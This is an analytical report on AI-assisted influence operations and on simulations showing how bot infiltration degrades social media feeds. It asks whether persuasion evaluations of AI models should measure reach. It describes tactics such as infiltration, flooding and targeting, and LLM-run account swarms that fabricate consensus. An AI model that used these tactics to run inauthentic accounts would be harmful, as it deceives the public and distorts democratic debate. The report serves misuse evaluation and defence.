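# Bot infiltration thresholds, AI-driven influence operations, and whether persuasion evaluations should measure reach

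## Fake accounts, limited attention and the two questions

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape public debate or decisions that relies at least partly on covert or deceptive activity. State agencies, commercial firms, political parties and activist groups all run them. The deception usually concerns the source, so a true story that a government posts under an invented person's name is part of an influence operation, while a lie that a minister tells in a speech is not. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), a report from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, similarly defines influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by actors who hide their identity or intentions.

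Influence operations on social media mainly use inauthentic accounts, which misrepresent who runs them. A person, software (a social bot), or both together may operate such an account. From 2019 onward, researchers at Indiana University published simulations suggesting that once a small critical fraction of a network's users follow inauthentic accounts, the quality of what everyone sees collapses, and that gaining those followers matters more than how catchy each message is. It is an open question what that result implies for accounts run by AI systems and for how developers test those systems.

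### The stages of an operation

An operation has to make content, build accounts to post it from, get the content seen, and then change what people think or do. A campaign in OpenAI's report shows that an operator can manage some of these steps better than others. In 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, very likely Russian, that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community with a street address in Israel. The content took little effort to produce. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, and ChatGPT wrote the social media posts that advertised them. Some of the social media accounts carried the institute's name and logo, while others posed as everyday users but did little except post its articles. The operation also used a set of Telegram channels, one of which posed as an American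 news outlet.

The campaign was less successful at getting seen. Typical posts drew few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories and rates an operation by how far its content spreads beyond its own accounts. This rating means the campaign was active on several platforms, with some signs that real audiences picked up its content. OpenAI did not estimate whether any reader came to think better of Russia.

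Investigators often divide the process into more stages. In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) drew on cases from the threat intelligence teams at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and set out ten phases: acquiring assets such as email addresses and accounts, disguising them, gathering information, coordinating, testing a platform's defences, evading detection, indiscriminate engagement, targeted engagement, compromising other people's accounts, and surviving a takedown. Not every operation goes through all ten.

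The two engagement phases matter most for who sees the content. In indiscriminate engagement, which Nimmo and Hutchins call "post and pray", the operator puts material online and leaves users to find it. For example, the Russian operation Secondary Infektion once posted a blog about European politics on a forum for Pakistan's civil service. Targeted engagement covers any way of putting content in front of a chosen audience, such as running advertisements, using fitting hashtags, replying to particular people, or submitting articles to real news outlets. "Engagement" here means the attempt to reach people, whether or not they respond. Spamouflage, a Chinese network, sometimes used popular hashtags but still typically got no response from anyone outside the operation.

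None of the ten phases is "changing minds", because Nimmo and Hutchins included only behaviour that an investigator can observe directly or demonstrate with high confidence, and a reader's change of mind rarely qualifies. The operator may not even want to change minds. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce an interview with two Clemson University researchers by remarking that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. So the last stage can be a new opinion, a vote, a decision to stay at home on election day, or just a new topic of conversation.

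### How a post gets to a reader

Most social platforms use one-way links between accounts. If Ana follows Ben, his posts can appear in her feed, the list of posts the app shows her. Ben doesn't see Ana's posts unless he follows her back. Reposting can spread a post beyond its author's followers. If Ben reposts something by Carla, Ana may see it even if she has never heard of Carla.

The simplest feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. This is the default on Bluesky, a microblogging service. *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (Failla, Mesina and Rossetti, 2026) examined 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes from February to September 2023. In 62.3 per cent of them, the user already followed the post's author, and in another 12.2 per cent, an account the user followed had shared the post. In total, 74.5 per cent involved posts that came, or could have come,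 through an account the user had chosen to follow. The data don't include posts that users read but didn't act on. Reposts can still bring many strangers into a chronological feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an analysis of Twitter before it became X, counted about 7,400 followed and 4,800 unfollowed accounts in users' chronological feeds. The unfollowed accounts appeared because somebody the user followed had retweeted them.

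Larger platforms draw on a wider pool of posts and mostly rank them by predicted engagement. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the steps in the code that X released in 2025. When a user opens the For You feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and others they don't. Machine-learning models then predict how the user will react to each post. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last step mixes the remaining posts with advertisements. The public code omits much of what decides the ranking, so outsiders can see roughly how the system works but can't compute what it would show. X has since published a newer version. According to Heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, its ranking component uses a model based on Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's xAI, to predict reactions from each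 user's past likes, replies, viewing time and blocks.

TikTok relies least on the follower network. Most views there come through a feed that recommends posts to people who do not follow the creator. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) points out that a post's reach therefore depends only loosely on its author's follower count.

These designs pose different problems for an operator. Where the feed follows the network, an account reaches nobody until it gains followers or is reposted by someone who has them. Where a recommender picks the posts, an unknown account can reach strangers if the system predicts that they will react, but an account with many followers may reach few of them.

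### Fifteen messages

People see only some of the posts in their social media feeds. In *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) limited each feed in the first Indiana simulation to 15 messages because that is roughly the average depth of a scrolling session on one social media app. Each new message enters at the top and, once the feed is full, the oldest falls off the bottom.

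When three fake messages arrive in a feed of 15 real ones, the three oldest real messages drop out because the feed has a fixed length. If each real message has a quality score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each fake one scores 0, the average quality of the feed falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A reader with unlimited time and no limit on the feed's length would read all 18 messages and lose only a few minutes.

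This displacement also affects what gets reposted, because people repost from what they see. When a fake message pushes another message out of a reader's feed, the reader may repost the fake message instead of the one it replaced. Fake messages can therefore take up room in the feeds of people who follow no fake accounts.

### Fake accounts and fake exposure

The number of fake accounts on a platform differs from the amount of fake material people see, though the two are easy to confuse. Three quantities help distinguish them. The account share, β, is the number of inauthentic accounts divided by the number of authentic ones. Infiltration, γ, is the probability that a given authentic user follows a given inauthentic account. The exposure share, s, is the fraction of the accounts a user follows that are inauthentic.

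Take a platform with 10,000 authentic users and 1,000 inauthentic accounts. The account share is 1,000 / 10,000, or 0.1. Let infiltration be 0.01. An average user then follows 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 inauthentic accounts, and an average inauthentic account has 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 authentic followers. A user who also follows 90 real accounts has an exposure share of 10 / 100, or 10 per cent. Another user on the same platform follows the same ten fakes and 490 real accounts; this user's exposure share is 2 per cent. In general, with B inauthentic accounts on the platform and k authentic accounts on a user's list,

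s = γB / (γB + k).

If the operator now registers 9,000 more accounts and none of them attracts a follower, the account share rises from 0.1 to 1.0. Infiltration falls to a tenth of its old value, because the same ten follows per user are spread over ten times as many fakes. The exposure share stays the same because nobody's feed has changed.

Even the exposure share counts accounts rather than posts. If the ten fake accounts in the first user's list post three times as often as the 90 real ones, they produce 30 posts for every 90 from the real accounts. That is a quarter of the total, or nearly four posts in a feed of 15.

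### Reach and persuasion

Reach is the number of real people who see an operation's content. Platforms report views and followers, which only approximate reach. One person who scrolls past a post ten times may add ten views, the operation's own accounts can add more, and many followers never look at the content.

Per-message persuasiveness is the average change in attitude or behaviour that one message or conversation causes among the people who receive it. To show that the message caused the change, a researcher needs a comparison group that did not receive it, and normally creates one by assigning people at random.

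An invented example shows how reach and effect per person combine. One operation holds chatbot conversations with 2,000 people and moves them by an average of 5 points on a 100-point attitude scale. Another shows a post to a million people and moves them by an average of 0.05 points. Multiplying gives 10,000 person-points for the conversations and 50,000 for the post, so the post has five times the total effect with a hundredth of the effect per person. But this calculation assumes that the effect measured in a trial is the same outside it, where people glance at a post between two others. If the trial overestimated the post's effect by just 0.05 points, the post's true total would be zero.

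Reach can also grow as readers pass things on, and researchers distinguish two patterns of spread. In simple contagion, each exposure has the same chance of passing something on. If a user has a one in ten chance of reposting a rumour each time it appears, the chance of a repost after three appearances is 1 − 0.9³, about 27 per cent, whether three friends posted it once each or one friend posted it three times. In complex contagion, people need reinforcement from several sources, so someone might join a boycott only after three different friends have joined, however insistent any one of them is. Complex contagion is harder to start from a single fake account, which gives an operator a reason to run several, since, as Lou and colleagues observe, people who accept information because it comes from multiple sources cannot assume online that those sources are authentic or independent.

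### The two questions

A threshold is a value of some quantity at which a small increase produces a disproportionately large change in the outcome. In the Indiana simulations, the quantity is infiltration and the outcome is the quality of what people see. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of networks of accounts run by large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, that coordinate and adapt with little human direction, infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. The simulated result would apply to these networks only if real platforms have such a threshold and the AI-run accounts win enough real followers to cross it.

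The other question is whether persuasion evaluations should also measure reach. Developers and outside bodies run evaluations to find out what a model could do in the wrong hands. A persuasion evaluation typically has people read a model's text or talk with the model, then measures how far their views have moved. This gives a measure of per-message persuasiveness. To measure reach, an evaluation would compare how many real people an operator could get content in front of with and without a model's help. The difference is uplift, which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without, judged by speed, scale and depth.

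Many people would conclude from the threshold that persuasion evaluations should measure reach. If the damage depends on how many users follow the fake accounts, and hardly at all on how good each message is, then an evaluation that scores messages one at a time measures the wrong thing. It would give a low risk rating to a model that writes bland posts but is very good at running accounts people want to follow.

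People who study real operations have also pointed to distribution as the hard part. Ben Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, argued in remarks carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI gave operators more volume and better translation but did not solve their main problem, which was getting content in front of people in a credible way. The essay *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* likewise argues that disinformation is easy to generate and that the bottleneck is distributing it. This view supports testing for reach, since a model's help would matter most at the hardest step. It also suggests that a test might find little uplift.

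However, the existence of a threshold gives weaker support for measuring reach than it seems to. Reach would be worth measuring even without a threshold, because it is a factor in the multiplication above at every level. And a real threshold in what people see would not settle what they come to believe, because people can share a message that doesn't change their minds. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, grants that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as unsettled. *Understanding Influence Operations in Social Media* criticises discussions that look only at how many people interacted with fake news or how many tweets bots sent. An evaluation that replaced persuasion with reach would be open to the same criticism.

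## The simulation behind the threshold claim

The threshold claim comes from an agent-based model, a computer program in which thousands of simulated users, or agents, each follow a few simple rules and the researcher observes the effect on the whole network. The Indiana group had used such models before. In 2012 it showed that a few posts can become very popular without being any better than the rest. In 2017 it tried to explain why false stories spread as widely as true ones, in a paper that it later retracted. The group added fake accounts to the model after that retraction.

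### Popularity without merit

In this literature, a meme is any piece of information that people can pass on, such as a hashtag, a link or a picture. Most memes on Twitter disappear quickly, and a very small number reach huge audiences. In *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention*, Weng, Flammini, Vespignani and Menczer (2012) asked whether this pattern would appear even if no meme had any advantage over another, such as being funnier, more important or shared by famous people.

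The researchers used data on 120 million retweets connected to 12.5 million users, according to the university's announcement, *Whether tweets live or die depends more on network, competition for attention* (2012). Each agent in their model kept a list of recent posts, passed some on to its neighbours in the network, and dropped posts from the list after a set time. Shortening that time makes attention scarcer and competition fiercer, according to the review article *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019). The simulated memes varied widely in popularity and lifetime, as real ones do. When the team removed either the network structure or the limit on attention, the results no longer matched the Twitter data. So differences in appeal are not needed to produce this variation, though they may still affect which meme becomes most popular.

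James Gleeson and colleagues later simplified the model enough to solve it mathematically, in *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (2013). Each user's screen holds a single meme, and every tweet replaces whatever was on the followers' screens. In certain limits, each appearance of a meme leads on average to one more, which physicists call a critical process. Most memes die early, and a few spread enormously by luck. This sense of "critical" is unrelated to the critical fraction of fake accounts that the group wrote about later.

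### The retracted paper

*Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information* (Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues, 2017) gave agents a preference for good information, which the 2012 agents lacked. Each new meme received a random quality score between 0 and 1. When an agent chose a message from its feed to reshare, the probability of picking each one was proportional to its score. If a feed held two messages, with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the agent would reshare the better one four times out of five.

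Qiu and colleagues tested whether this preference in individuals would show up in the network as a whole. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is based on how often the better of two memes is also the more popular. It equals 1 if quality and popularity always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. In their simulations, τ fell when agents looked at fewer messages at a time, and also when more new memes were arriving.

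They then looked for these values on real platforms. In a sample of a million Twitter users, about 75 per cent of the average user's posts were original and the rest were retweets. In about ten million scrolling sessions on the Tumblr app, users stopped at an average of about 14 posts per session, counting a stop as a scroll of at least 500 pixels followed by a pause of at least a second. The 15-message feeds in the later models are based on this kind of data.

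The published paper concluded that under realistic conditions low-quality information was as likely to go viral as high-quality information. This seemed to fit Facebook data on 1,125 news articles about rumours, in which articles that spread false claims were shared as widely as those that corrected them or supported true ones. But in the spring of 2018 one of the researchers found errors in the calculations, as Lee reported in *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted*. The team asked the journal to withdraw the paper, which it did in January 2019. According to an editor's note on Akpan's *Study retracted* (2017), an article for the American broadcaster PBS, the causes were a software bug and a discrepancy in the modelling.

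The corrected text has a τ of about 0.17. If no two memes tied, the better of two memes would be the more popular one in about 58 or 59 cases out of 100. Quality therefore gives a small advantage, and the corrected model can't explain why false stories did just as well as true ones. Menczer told Lee that limited attention was important but did not seem sufficient by itself, and that the group's next work would include other factors, such as bots.

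### One time step

Lou and colleagues built one network of authentic users and another of fake accounts, then joined them at a chosen level of infiltration, γ. The fake accounts reach only each other and do no harm at γ = 0, while every authentic user follows all of them at γ = 1.

At each step of the simulation, the program picks one agent at random. With probability μ, the agent posts a new message. Otherwise, it reshares one of the 15 messages in its feed. Either way, the message enters the feed of each of the agent's followers and displaces the oldest message there. The steps repeat until the average quality in the network stabilizes.

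Every message has a quality, q, and an appeal, both between 0 and 1. Quality stands for whatever makes a message worth having, such as accuracy or originality. Appeal, which Lou and colleagues call fitness, is what moves an agent to reshare. Fake messages always have a quality of zero, but their appeal can be high. Agents can't see quality. In the early model, the probability that an agent picks message m is its appeal divided by the total appeal of everything in the feed:

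P(m) = f(m) / Σ f(j),

where f is appeal and the sum runs over all the messages j in the feed.

Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, rebuilt the model under the name SimSoM and added two things that real feeds take into account:

P(m) = a(m) e(m) r(m) / Σ a(j) e(j) r(j).

Here a is appeal, e is engagement and r is recency. Engagement is the number of times accounts the agent follows have shared the message. Recency starts at 1 when the message arrives and decays with its age t as exp(−0.4 t^0.4), so it falls to 0.67 after one unit of time and 0.37 after ten.

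In an invented feed of three messages, the first has just arrived, with an appeal of 0.2 and one share, so its weight is 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2. The second has the same appeal and an age of ten, but three friends have shared it, so its weight is 0.2 × 3 × 0.37, or about 0.22. The third is a fake with the maximum appeal of 1, one share and an age of ten, so its weight is about 0.37. The agent is most likely to reshare the fake, with a probability of about 47 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the widely shared message and 25 per cent for the new one.

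Both models treat resharing as simple contagion. Neither represents beliefs, so resharing a fake message does not mean that an agent has come to accept it.

### How the models measure quality

The main outcome in both models is Q, the average quality of everything in authentic users' feeds:

Q = (1 / σN) Σ q,

where N is the number of authentic users, σ is the feed size, and the sum runs over every message in every one of their feeds. The average gives each user equal weight, whether the user has ten followers or ten thousand.

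Truong and colleagues report Q relative to a run without fake accounts. In SimSoM, this ratio is the share of the feed that authentic messages occupy. The researchers drew the quality of authentic messages from a distribution with an average of about 0.9 and drew their appeal separately, so authentic messages that spread widely are no better, on average, than those that don't. If a feed holds 12 authentic messages and three fakes, which have zero quality, its average quality is 12 × 0.9 / 15, or 0.72, and its relative quality is 0.72 / 0.9, or 80 per cent. A relative quality of 50 per cent means that fake messages have taken half the places in people's feeds.

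Q is harder to interpret in the early model, because Lou and colleagues set the appeal of an authentic message equal to its quality. Resharing therefore favours better messages, and fake accounts can lower Q both by taking up space and by interfering with that selection. The deception parameter, φ, which runs from 1 to 10, adds a complication. At φ = 1, authentic and fake messages have the same range of appeal, with an average of a third. Raising φ makes fake messages more appealing and authentic ones less so. At φ = 10, new fake messages have an average appeal of 0.48 and new authentic messages 0.08. Because an authentic message's quality equals its appeal, the average quality of new authentic messages also drops to 0.08. Some of the apparent damage from deception would therefore occur even with no fake accounts in the network.

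SimSoM avoids this problem. Authentic messages keep the same quality and appeal throughout, and φ is the probability that a fake message gets the maximum appeal of 1. The average authentic message has an appeal of about 0.17, so at φ = 1 every fake message is about six times as appealing as the average authentic one. SimSoM also models flooding with a parameter θ, the number of times a fake account can share a message. Repeated sharing makes the message look more popular than it is and raises the engagement term in the formula.

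### The settings

The two versions differ most in the network.

| Setting | Early model | SimSoM |
|---|---|---|
| Network of authentic users | Computer-generated, with hubs and clusters | Derived from Twitter data, June 2017 |
| Authentic users (N) | 10,000 (1,000 in some runs) | 10,006 |
| Authentic accounts each user follows | 3 | About 180 on average |
| Account share (β) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Inauthentic accounts | 1,000 (100 in the smaller runs) | About 500 |
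| Chance of posting something new (μ) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Feed size | 15 | 15 |
| Basis for resharing | Appeal | Appeal, engagement and recency |
| Infiltration tested (γ) | 0.1% to 100% | 0.01% to 10% |
| Runs per setting | 20 | 10 |

Both networks contain hubs, which are accounts with far more followers than most, and clusters, in which accounts that follow each other tend to follow the same other accounts. Lou and colleagues built theirs by adding one account at a time. Each new account follows three existing accounts and often copies its choices from an account it already follows, which makes popular accounts more popular.

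Truong and colleagues began with Twitter users who had shared at least ten links to news sources in a month, including at least one to a low-quality source, and left out likely bots. They kept the most densely connected core of this group, then deleted links between users at random until the average user followed about as many accounts as in the original data. The resulting network isn't a cross-section of Twitter. It is a politically active community that already shares some low-quality information and has separate left-leaning and right-leaning clusters.

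The share of fake accounts is a rough guess in both versions. Lou and colleagues relied on an estimate that 9 to 15 per cent of Twitter accounts used automation, and Truong and colleagues used a lower estimate of the number of bots. The exact value matters less than it seems to because, as Truong and colleagues point out, adding more fake accounts has the same effect on quality in the model as having more people follow the existing ones. They therefore fixed β and varied γ.

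### The drop near one per cent

In the early model, quality fell as infiltration rose. Lou and colleagues describe an abrupt transition once authentic users follow 1 per cent or more of the fake accounts. The variety of memes in circulation also dropped sharply at about that point, as did τ, which measures whether better memes became more popular.

Deceptive content also did damage, but mainly below the transition. Above 1 per cent, quality was already so low that making the deceptive content more appealing changed little. The idea that winning followers matters more than writing catchy messages comes from this result. In the abstract, Lou and colleagues wrote that "infiltrating a critical fraction of the network" does more damage than attention-grabbing content or targeting influential users.

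The results were similar when Lou and colleagues changed the artificial network's size or clustering, rewired it so that every account had at least one follower, or let μ vary between agents as it does on Twitter. But they kept three follows per agent as their standard setting, and the 1 per cent is a level of infiltration, not a share of exposure.

### The later results

The effects in SimSoM were less dramatic. When Truong and colleagues raised infiltration to 10 per cent, with no flooding and no extra appeal, relative quality fell to less than half. They tested the other two tactics with infiltration held at 1 per cent. Flooding the network 64-fold brought relative quality below 70 per cent, and giving every fake message the maximum appeal brought it to about 70 per cent. The 64-fold figure comes from the published paper; their December 2023 preprint gave the flooding result for a 32-fold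 increase.

Combining tactics reduced quality further, but their effects were not additive. With infiltration at 10 per cent, either maximum flooding or maximum appeal reduced quality to 40 per cent, and both together reduced it to 30 per cent. With infiltration at 1 per cent, flooding and appeal together did only marginally more harm than either alone.

In the early model, the sharp transition began at 1 per cent infiltration. The SimSoM figures imply that quality at that level was at least about 70 per cent of normal without flooding or extra appeal, since those tactics can only lower it. Even when every fake message was as appealing as the program allowed, authentic messages still held more than two-thirds of the places in people's feeds at 1 per cent infiltration. Truong and colleagues describe no abrupt transition at any level of infiltration. They do not use the phrase "critical fraction"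 in their abstract, where they describe infiltration as the tactic most likely to make low-quality content go viral. Their closest statement to the earlier claim is a remark in the discussion that fake accounts can do drastic damage to quality even if few people in the community follow them.

Only the ranking survives from the early model, with infiltration first. The selection formula suggests a reason. Appeal and engagement affect whether an agent reshares a message only if the message is already in its feed. A fake account with many followers puts each new post, however dull, directly into the feeds of all its followers, who can then reshare it.

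The ranking depends on which settings the researchers compared. The worst result for infiltration comes from a setting in which each fake account has about a thousand followers in a community of ten thousand, while the results for appeal and flooding come from one in which each has about a hundred. SimSoM therefore supports the claim that a tenfold increase in followers does more harm than a large increase in appeal. Appeal still matters, since maximum appeal reduced quality by up to 30 per cent at the lower level of infiltration. In the model, appeal doesn't affect who follows whom, but on a real platform an account whose posts people like will probably gain followers, so better content may be one way to raise infiltration.

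### Shares and views

Platforms usually let researchers count a post's reshares, but not how many people saw it. Researchers can count both in a simulation. Truong and colleagues counted an agent as exposed if a message was in its feed when its turn came, and found that exposures outnumbered reshares by roughly ten to one.

Views grew more slowly than reshares, in proportion to reshares raised to a power of about 0.8 for fake messages and 0.56 for authentic ones. With ten times as many reshares, a fake message got about six times as many views, while an authentic one got fewer than four times as many. If real platforms behave the same way, share counts will exaggerate how far the most viral posts lead the rest in views, and will understate how fast fake posts gain views compared with authentic ones.

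### Why targeting hubs does less damage

Lou and colleagues tested whether fake accounts do more harm by targeting users with large followings, whose reposts reach more people. They made users with more followers more likely to follow fake accounts, while keeping the average number of followers per fake account the same. At low infiltration, this did slightly more harm than spreading the follows at random, mostly when agents reshared a lot and posted little of their own. With μ at the more realistic 0.75, targeting made almost no difference up to an infiltration of 1 per cent. Above that, it did less harm than random following.

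The reason is that each feed holds a limited number of messages. For example, if one hub and nine ordinary users have feeds with 15 places each, there are 150 places in all. An operator who sends five fake messages to each of the ten users fills 50 places, a third of the total. If the operator instead sends 32 of the 50 fakes to the hub and two to each of the others, the hub's feed can hold only 15, so the other 17 replace earlier fakes. Fakes then fill 15 + 18 = 33 places, or 22 per cent.

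The hub's large following makes up for only part of this loss. Even a hub whose feed is entirely fake shares just one message per turn, and in SimSoM it spends half of its turns on its own posts, so most of the fakes in its feed expire before it can pass them on. Lou and colleagues' measurements confirmed that targeting concentrated low-quality messages in the hubs' feeds, while some users with few followers saw hardly any.

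Truong and colleagues repeated the test on the Twitter network at 10 per cent infiltration and added other kinds of target. Average quality was significantly higher when the fake accounts targeted hubs, people who often shared misinformation, liberals or conservatives than when they targeted users at random. Posts from fake accounts aimed at one political side circulated within that cluster until they were out of date, which spared the other side.

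Truong and colleagues shuffled the links of the Twitter network to make versions with and without hubs, and with and without clusters. Clusters made no significant difference when following was random. Hubs lowered quality, making the network more vulnerable, because accounts with many followers also tended to follow many others in this network. Authentic messages crowded into the hubs' feeds and pushed each other out, while the fake messages were spread evenly over everyone.

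Targeting could still be useful to a real operator. It does less damage here because Q is an average over all users. An operator who wants to reach the voters of one district or a few hundred journalists doesn't care about that average, and the targeted users in the simulations did end up with worse feeds. Truong and colleagues say that targeting backfires only if the aim is to spread content across the whole community. They leave open what happens when the operator has limited resources, which is when choosing targets carefully would matter most.

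### The comparison with Twitter data

Lou and colleagues could not test the model by releasing fake accounts on a real platform, so they checked whether it reproduced patterns already seen there. They returned to the puzzle that the retracted paper had failed to solve. Low-quality and high-quality stories had almost the same distribution of popularity, both in the 2017 Facebook data and in a separate set of articles on Twitter. The model could not reproduce this without fake accounts, but it could with a low level of infiltration and no extra appeal for the fakes. With more infiltration or more appeal, low-quality messages became more popular than high-quality ones, as Vosoughi, Roy and Aral had found in 2018 for false news on Twitter.

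The model's match with the real patterns is weak evidence that fake accounts caused them. Lou and colleagues added the fake accounts after learning that the model failed without them. Two adjustable parameters then let the model match equal popularity in one dataset and unequal popularity in another. They present this flexibility as a strength because studies define low-quality information in different ways, but it also means few findings about virality would have counted against the model.

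Lou and colleagues also compared amplification in the simulation with amplification on Twitter. On Twitter, when likely bots posted more links to an article from a low-credibility source, posts by likely humans rose more than proportionally. Articles from fact-checkers showed no such effect. The simulation produced the same kind of relationship for low-quality memes, but they ran it at an infiltration of 50 per cent, where every user follows half of all the fake accounts. That is fifty times the supposed threshold, so the match is weak evidence about what happens near 1 per cent.

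Vosoughi and colleagues attributed the success of false news to its novelty, which in SimSoM would count as appeal. In the 2023 preprint, Truong and colleagues wrote that their results appeared to be at odds with this, because even maximum appeal did not make fake messages as viral as high infiltration did. In the milder published version, they say that appeal does make fake messages spread further, in line with the novelty explanation, but that infiltration does so most effectively. They still suggest that novelty may not be the main reason why false news goes viral. They also argue that studies of real data could miss part of the role of fake accounts. Researchers can remove posts that fake accounts started, but if a fake account reshared a real person's post, the reshares that followed will usually still count as human.

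## What the one per cent figure measures

The 1 per cent at which quality collapsed in the early Indiana model is γ, the probability that a given authentic user follows a given fake account. It is not the share of accounts that are fake. Lou and colleagues kept the ratio of fake to authentic accounts at 0.1 while they varied infiltration, so about one account in eleven was fake in every run. The effect of a given γ on a user's feed depends on how many fake accounts there are and how many real ones the user follows.

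### Ten fakes and three people

At an infiltration of 1 per cent, a user in the early model's standard network follows ten of the 1,000 fake accounts and three authentic accounts. The exposure share, s, is therefore 10 / 13, or 77 per cent. Across the network, authentic users follow fake accounts about 100,000 times and each other only 30,000 times. Quality is likely to fall under those conditions.

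The damage also extends across the whole network. Each fake account is followed by 1 per cent of users, so the probability that a user follows none of the 1,000 fakes is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about one in 23,000. In a network of 10,000 users, probably everyone follows at least one.

Summaries of the result tend to lose this distinction. Even the abstract by Lou and colleagues uses the phrase "critical fraction of the network", which is easy to misread. In their 2020 Scientific American article *Information Overload Helps Fake News Spread, and Social Media Knows It*, Menczer and the psychologist Thomas Hills correctly defined the parameter as the probability that an authentic agent will follow bots, but wrote in the next sentence that bots can suppress quality "by infiltrating only a small fraction of the network".

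In SimSoM, the later model, the same 1 per cent figure represents much milder infiltration. Truong and colleagues simulated about 500 fake accounts, and the average user followed about 180 real ones. At 1 per cent infiltration, that user also follows five fakes, an exposure share of 2.7 per cent. At 10 per cent, the highest level they tested, the user follows 50 fakes, and the exposure share is 22 per cent. To reach that level, an operator needs about 500,000 follows from a community of ten thousand people.

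### A threshold that moves

The exposure share reaches one half when a user follows as many fakes as real accounts. With k real accounts on the user's list and βN fakes on the platform, this happens at

γ = k / (βN).

In the early model that is 3 / 1,000, or 0.3 per cent. In SimSoM it is 180 / 500, or 36 per cent, which is 120 times as high. So we can't apply an infiltration percentage from one network to another without knowing how many fakes there are and how many accounts people follow.

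The infiltration needed to make half of the average user's list fake also depends on the size of the network. Suppose SimSoM had 100 million authentic users instead of ten thousand, with the same account share and the same 180 follows each. There would be five million fakes, and the infiltration needed would be only 0.0036 per cent. The operator's task would be no easier, because each fake would still need 3,600 followers, as in the small network. The number of followers needed per fake account is k / β, whatever N is. In the early model, where people follow few accounts, the equivalent is 30 followers.

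One robustness check by Lou and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. They reported similar results for networks of different sizes, but in their smaller runs, with 100 fakes, 1 per cent infiltration means one fake for every three real accounts, an exposure share of 25 per cent instead of 77. There is no conflict if "similar" refers to the general shape of the curve and the ranking of the tactics. But if the drop still occurred at 1 per cent infiltration, something other than the exposure share must have helped determine where it occurred.

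The account share is no better as a measure of danger. *How many bots are on Twitter?* (Yang and Menczer, 2022), the source of SimSoM's value of 0.05, argues that counting bots does not measure the harm they do. Some accounts are part human and part software, and some spammers post legitimate material as cover, so any division into authentic and inauthentic accounts will misclassify some.

### From follows to feeds

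Fake messages also reach people through reposts, which the exposure share leaves out. Neither Indiana paper gives a formula for the total, so the approximation below is this report's own. It assumes that all accounts post equally often, all feeds have the same mix, and users choose what to repost at random. Let x be the fraction of messages in a typical user's feed that originally came from fake accounts.

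A message in the feed then comes directly from a fake account with probability s. Otherwise it comes from a real account, which reposts something with probability 1 − μ, and the reposted message is fake with probability x. So

x = s + (1 − s)(1 − μ)x,

which rearranges to

x = s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − μ)).

If the user follows b fakes and k real accounts, this is the same as b / (b + μk). The real accounts count only for the fraction μ of their posts that are new, since their reposts repeat the mix already in circulation. With μ at 0.75 in the early model and 0.5 in SimSoM, the estimates are:

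| Infiltration (γ) | Early model: fakes followed | Exposure share (s) | Fake share of feed (x) | SimSoM: fakes followed | Exposure share (s) | Fake share of feed (x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 25% | 31% | 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 50% | 57% | 1.5 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 10 | 77% | 82% | 5 | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 100 | 97% | 98% | 50 | 22% | 36% |
| 36% | 360 | 99% | 99% | 180 | 50% | 67% |

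The estimated fake share rises smoothly in both versions, fastest at the start. In the early model, the first fake account a user follows raises the share from zero to 31 per cent, while the tenth adds less than two percentage points. A threshold would instead mean little harm up to some level and a great deal just beyond it.

A smooth curve like this can still look like a threshold on a graph. If each step along the horizontal axis multiplies infiltration by ten, a natural choice for a range of 0.1 to 100 per cent, the curve becomes S-shaped and seems to rise suddenly in the middle. The estimate puts most of the damage below 1 per cent, so it doesn't explain why Lou and colleagues saw an abrupt transition at 1 per cent and above. But the way a feed fills with posts from followed accounts doesn't make 1 per cent a special value.

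If there were a threshold, a platform could tolerate some fake accounts as long as infiltration stayed below it. On the smooth curve no level of infiltration is safe, and removing a few fakes helps most where there are few to begin with. The first countermeasure Truong and colleagues recommend is to make infiltration harder and get better at detecting and removing deceptive accounts, which makes sense whether or not there is a threshold.

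### Where the estimate fails

For SimSoM at 10 per cent infiltration, the estimate gives a fake share of 36 per cent, and so a relative quality of 0.64. The simulation gave a relative quality below 0.5, so the estimate is too optimistic, probably for several reasons.

People differ in how many accounts they follow. Fifty fake accounts make up about 5 per cent of the list of a user who follows 1,000 real accounts, but half the list of a user who follows 50. Because the quality measure gives every user equal weight, users who follow few accounts lower the average by more than users who follow many raise it. If half the users follow 60 real accounts and the other half follow 300, the average number followed is still 180, but the average exposure share rises from 22 to 30 per cent. If follower counts are as unequal as the numbers of accounts followed, the same reasoning gives a relative quality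 of about 0.59.

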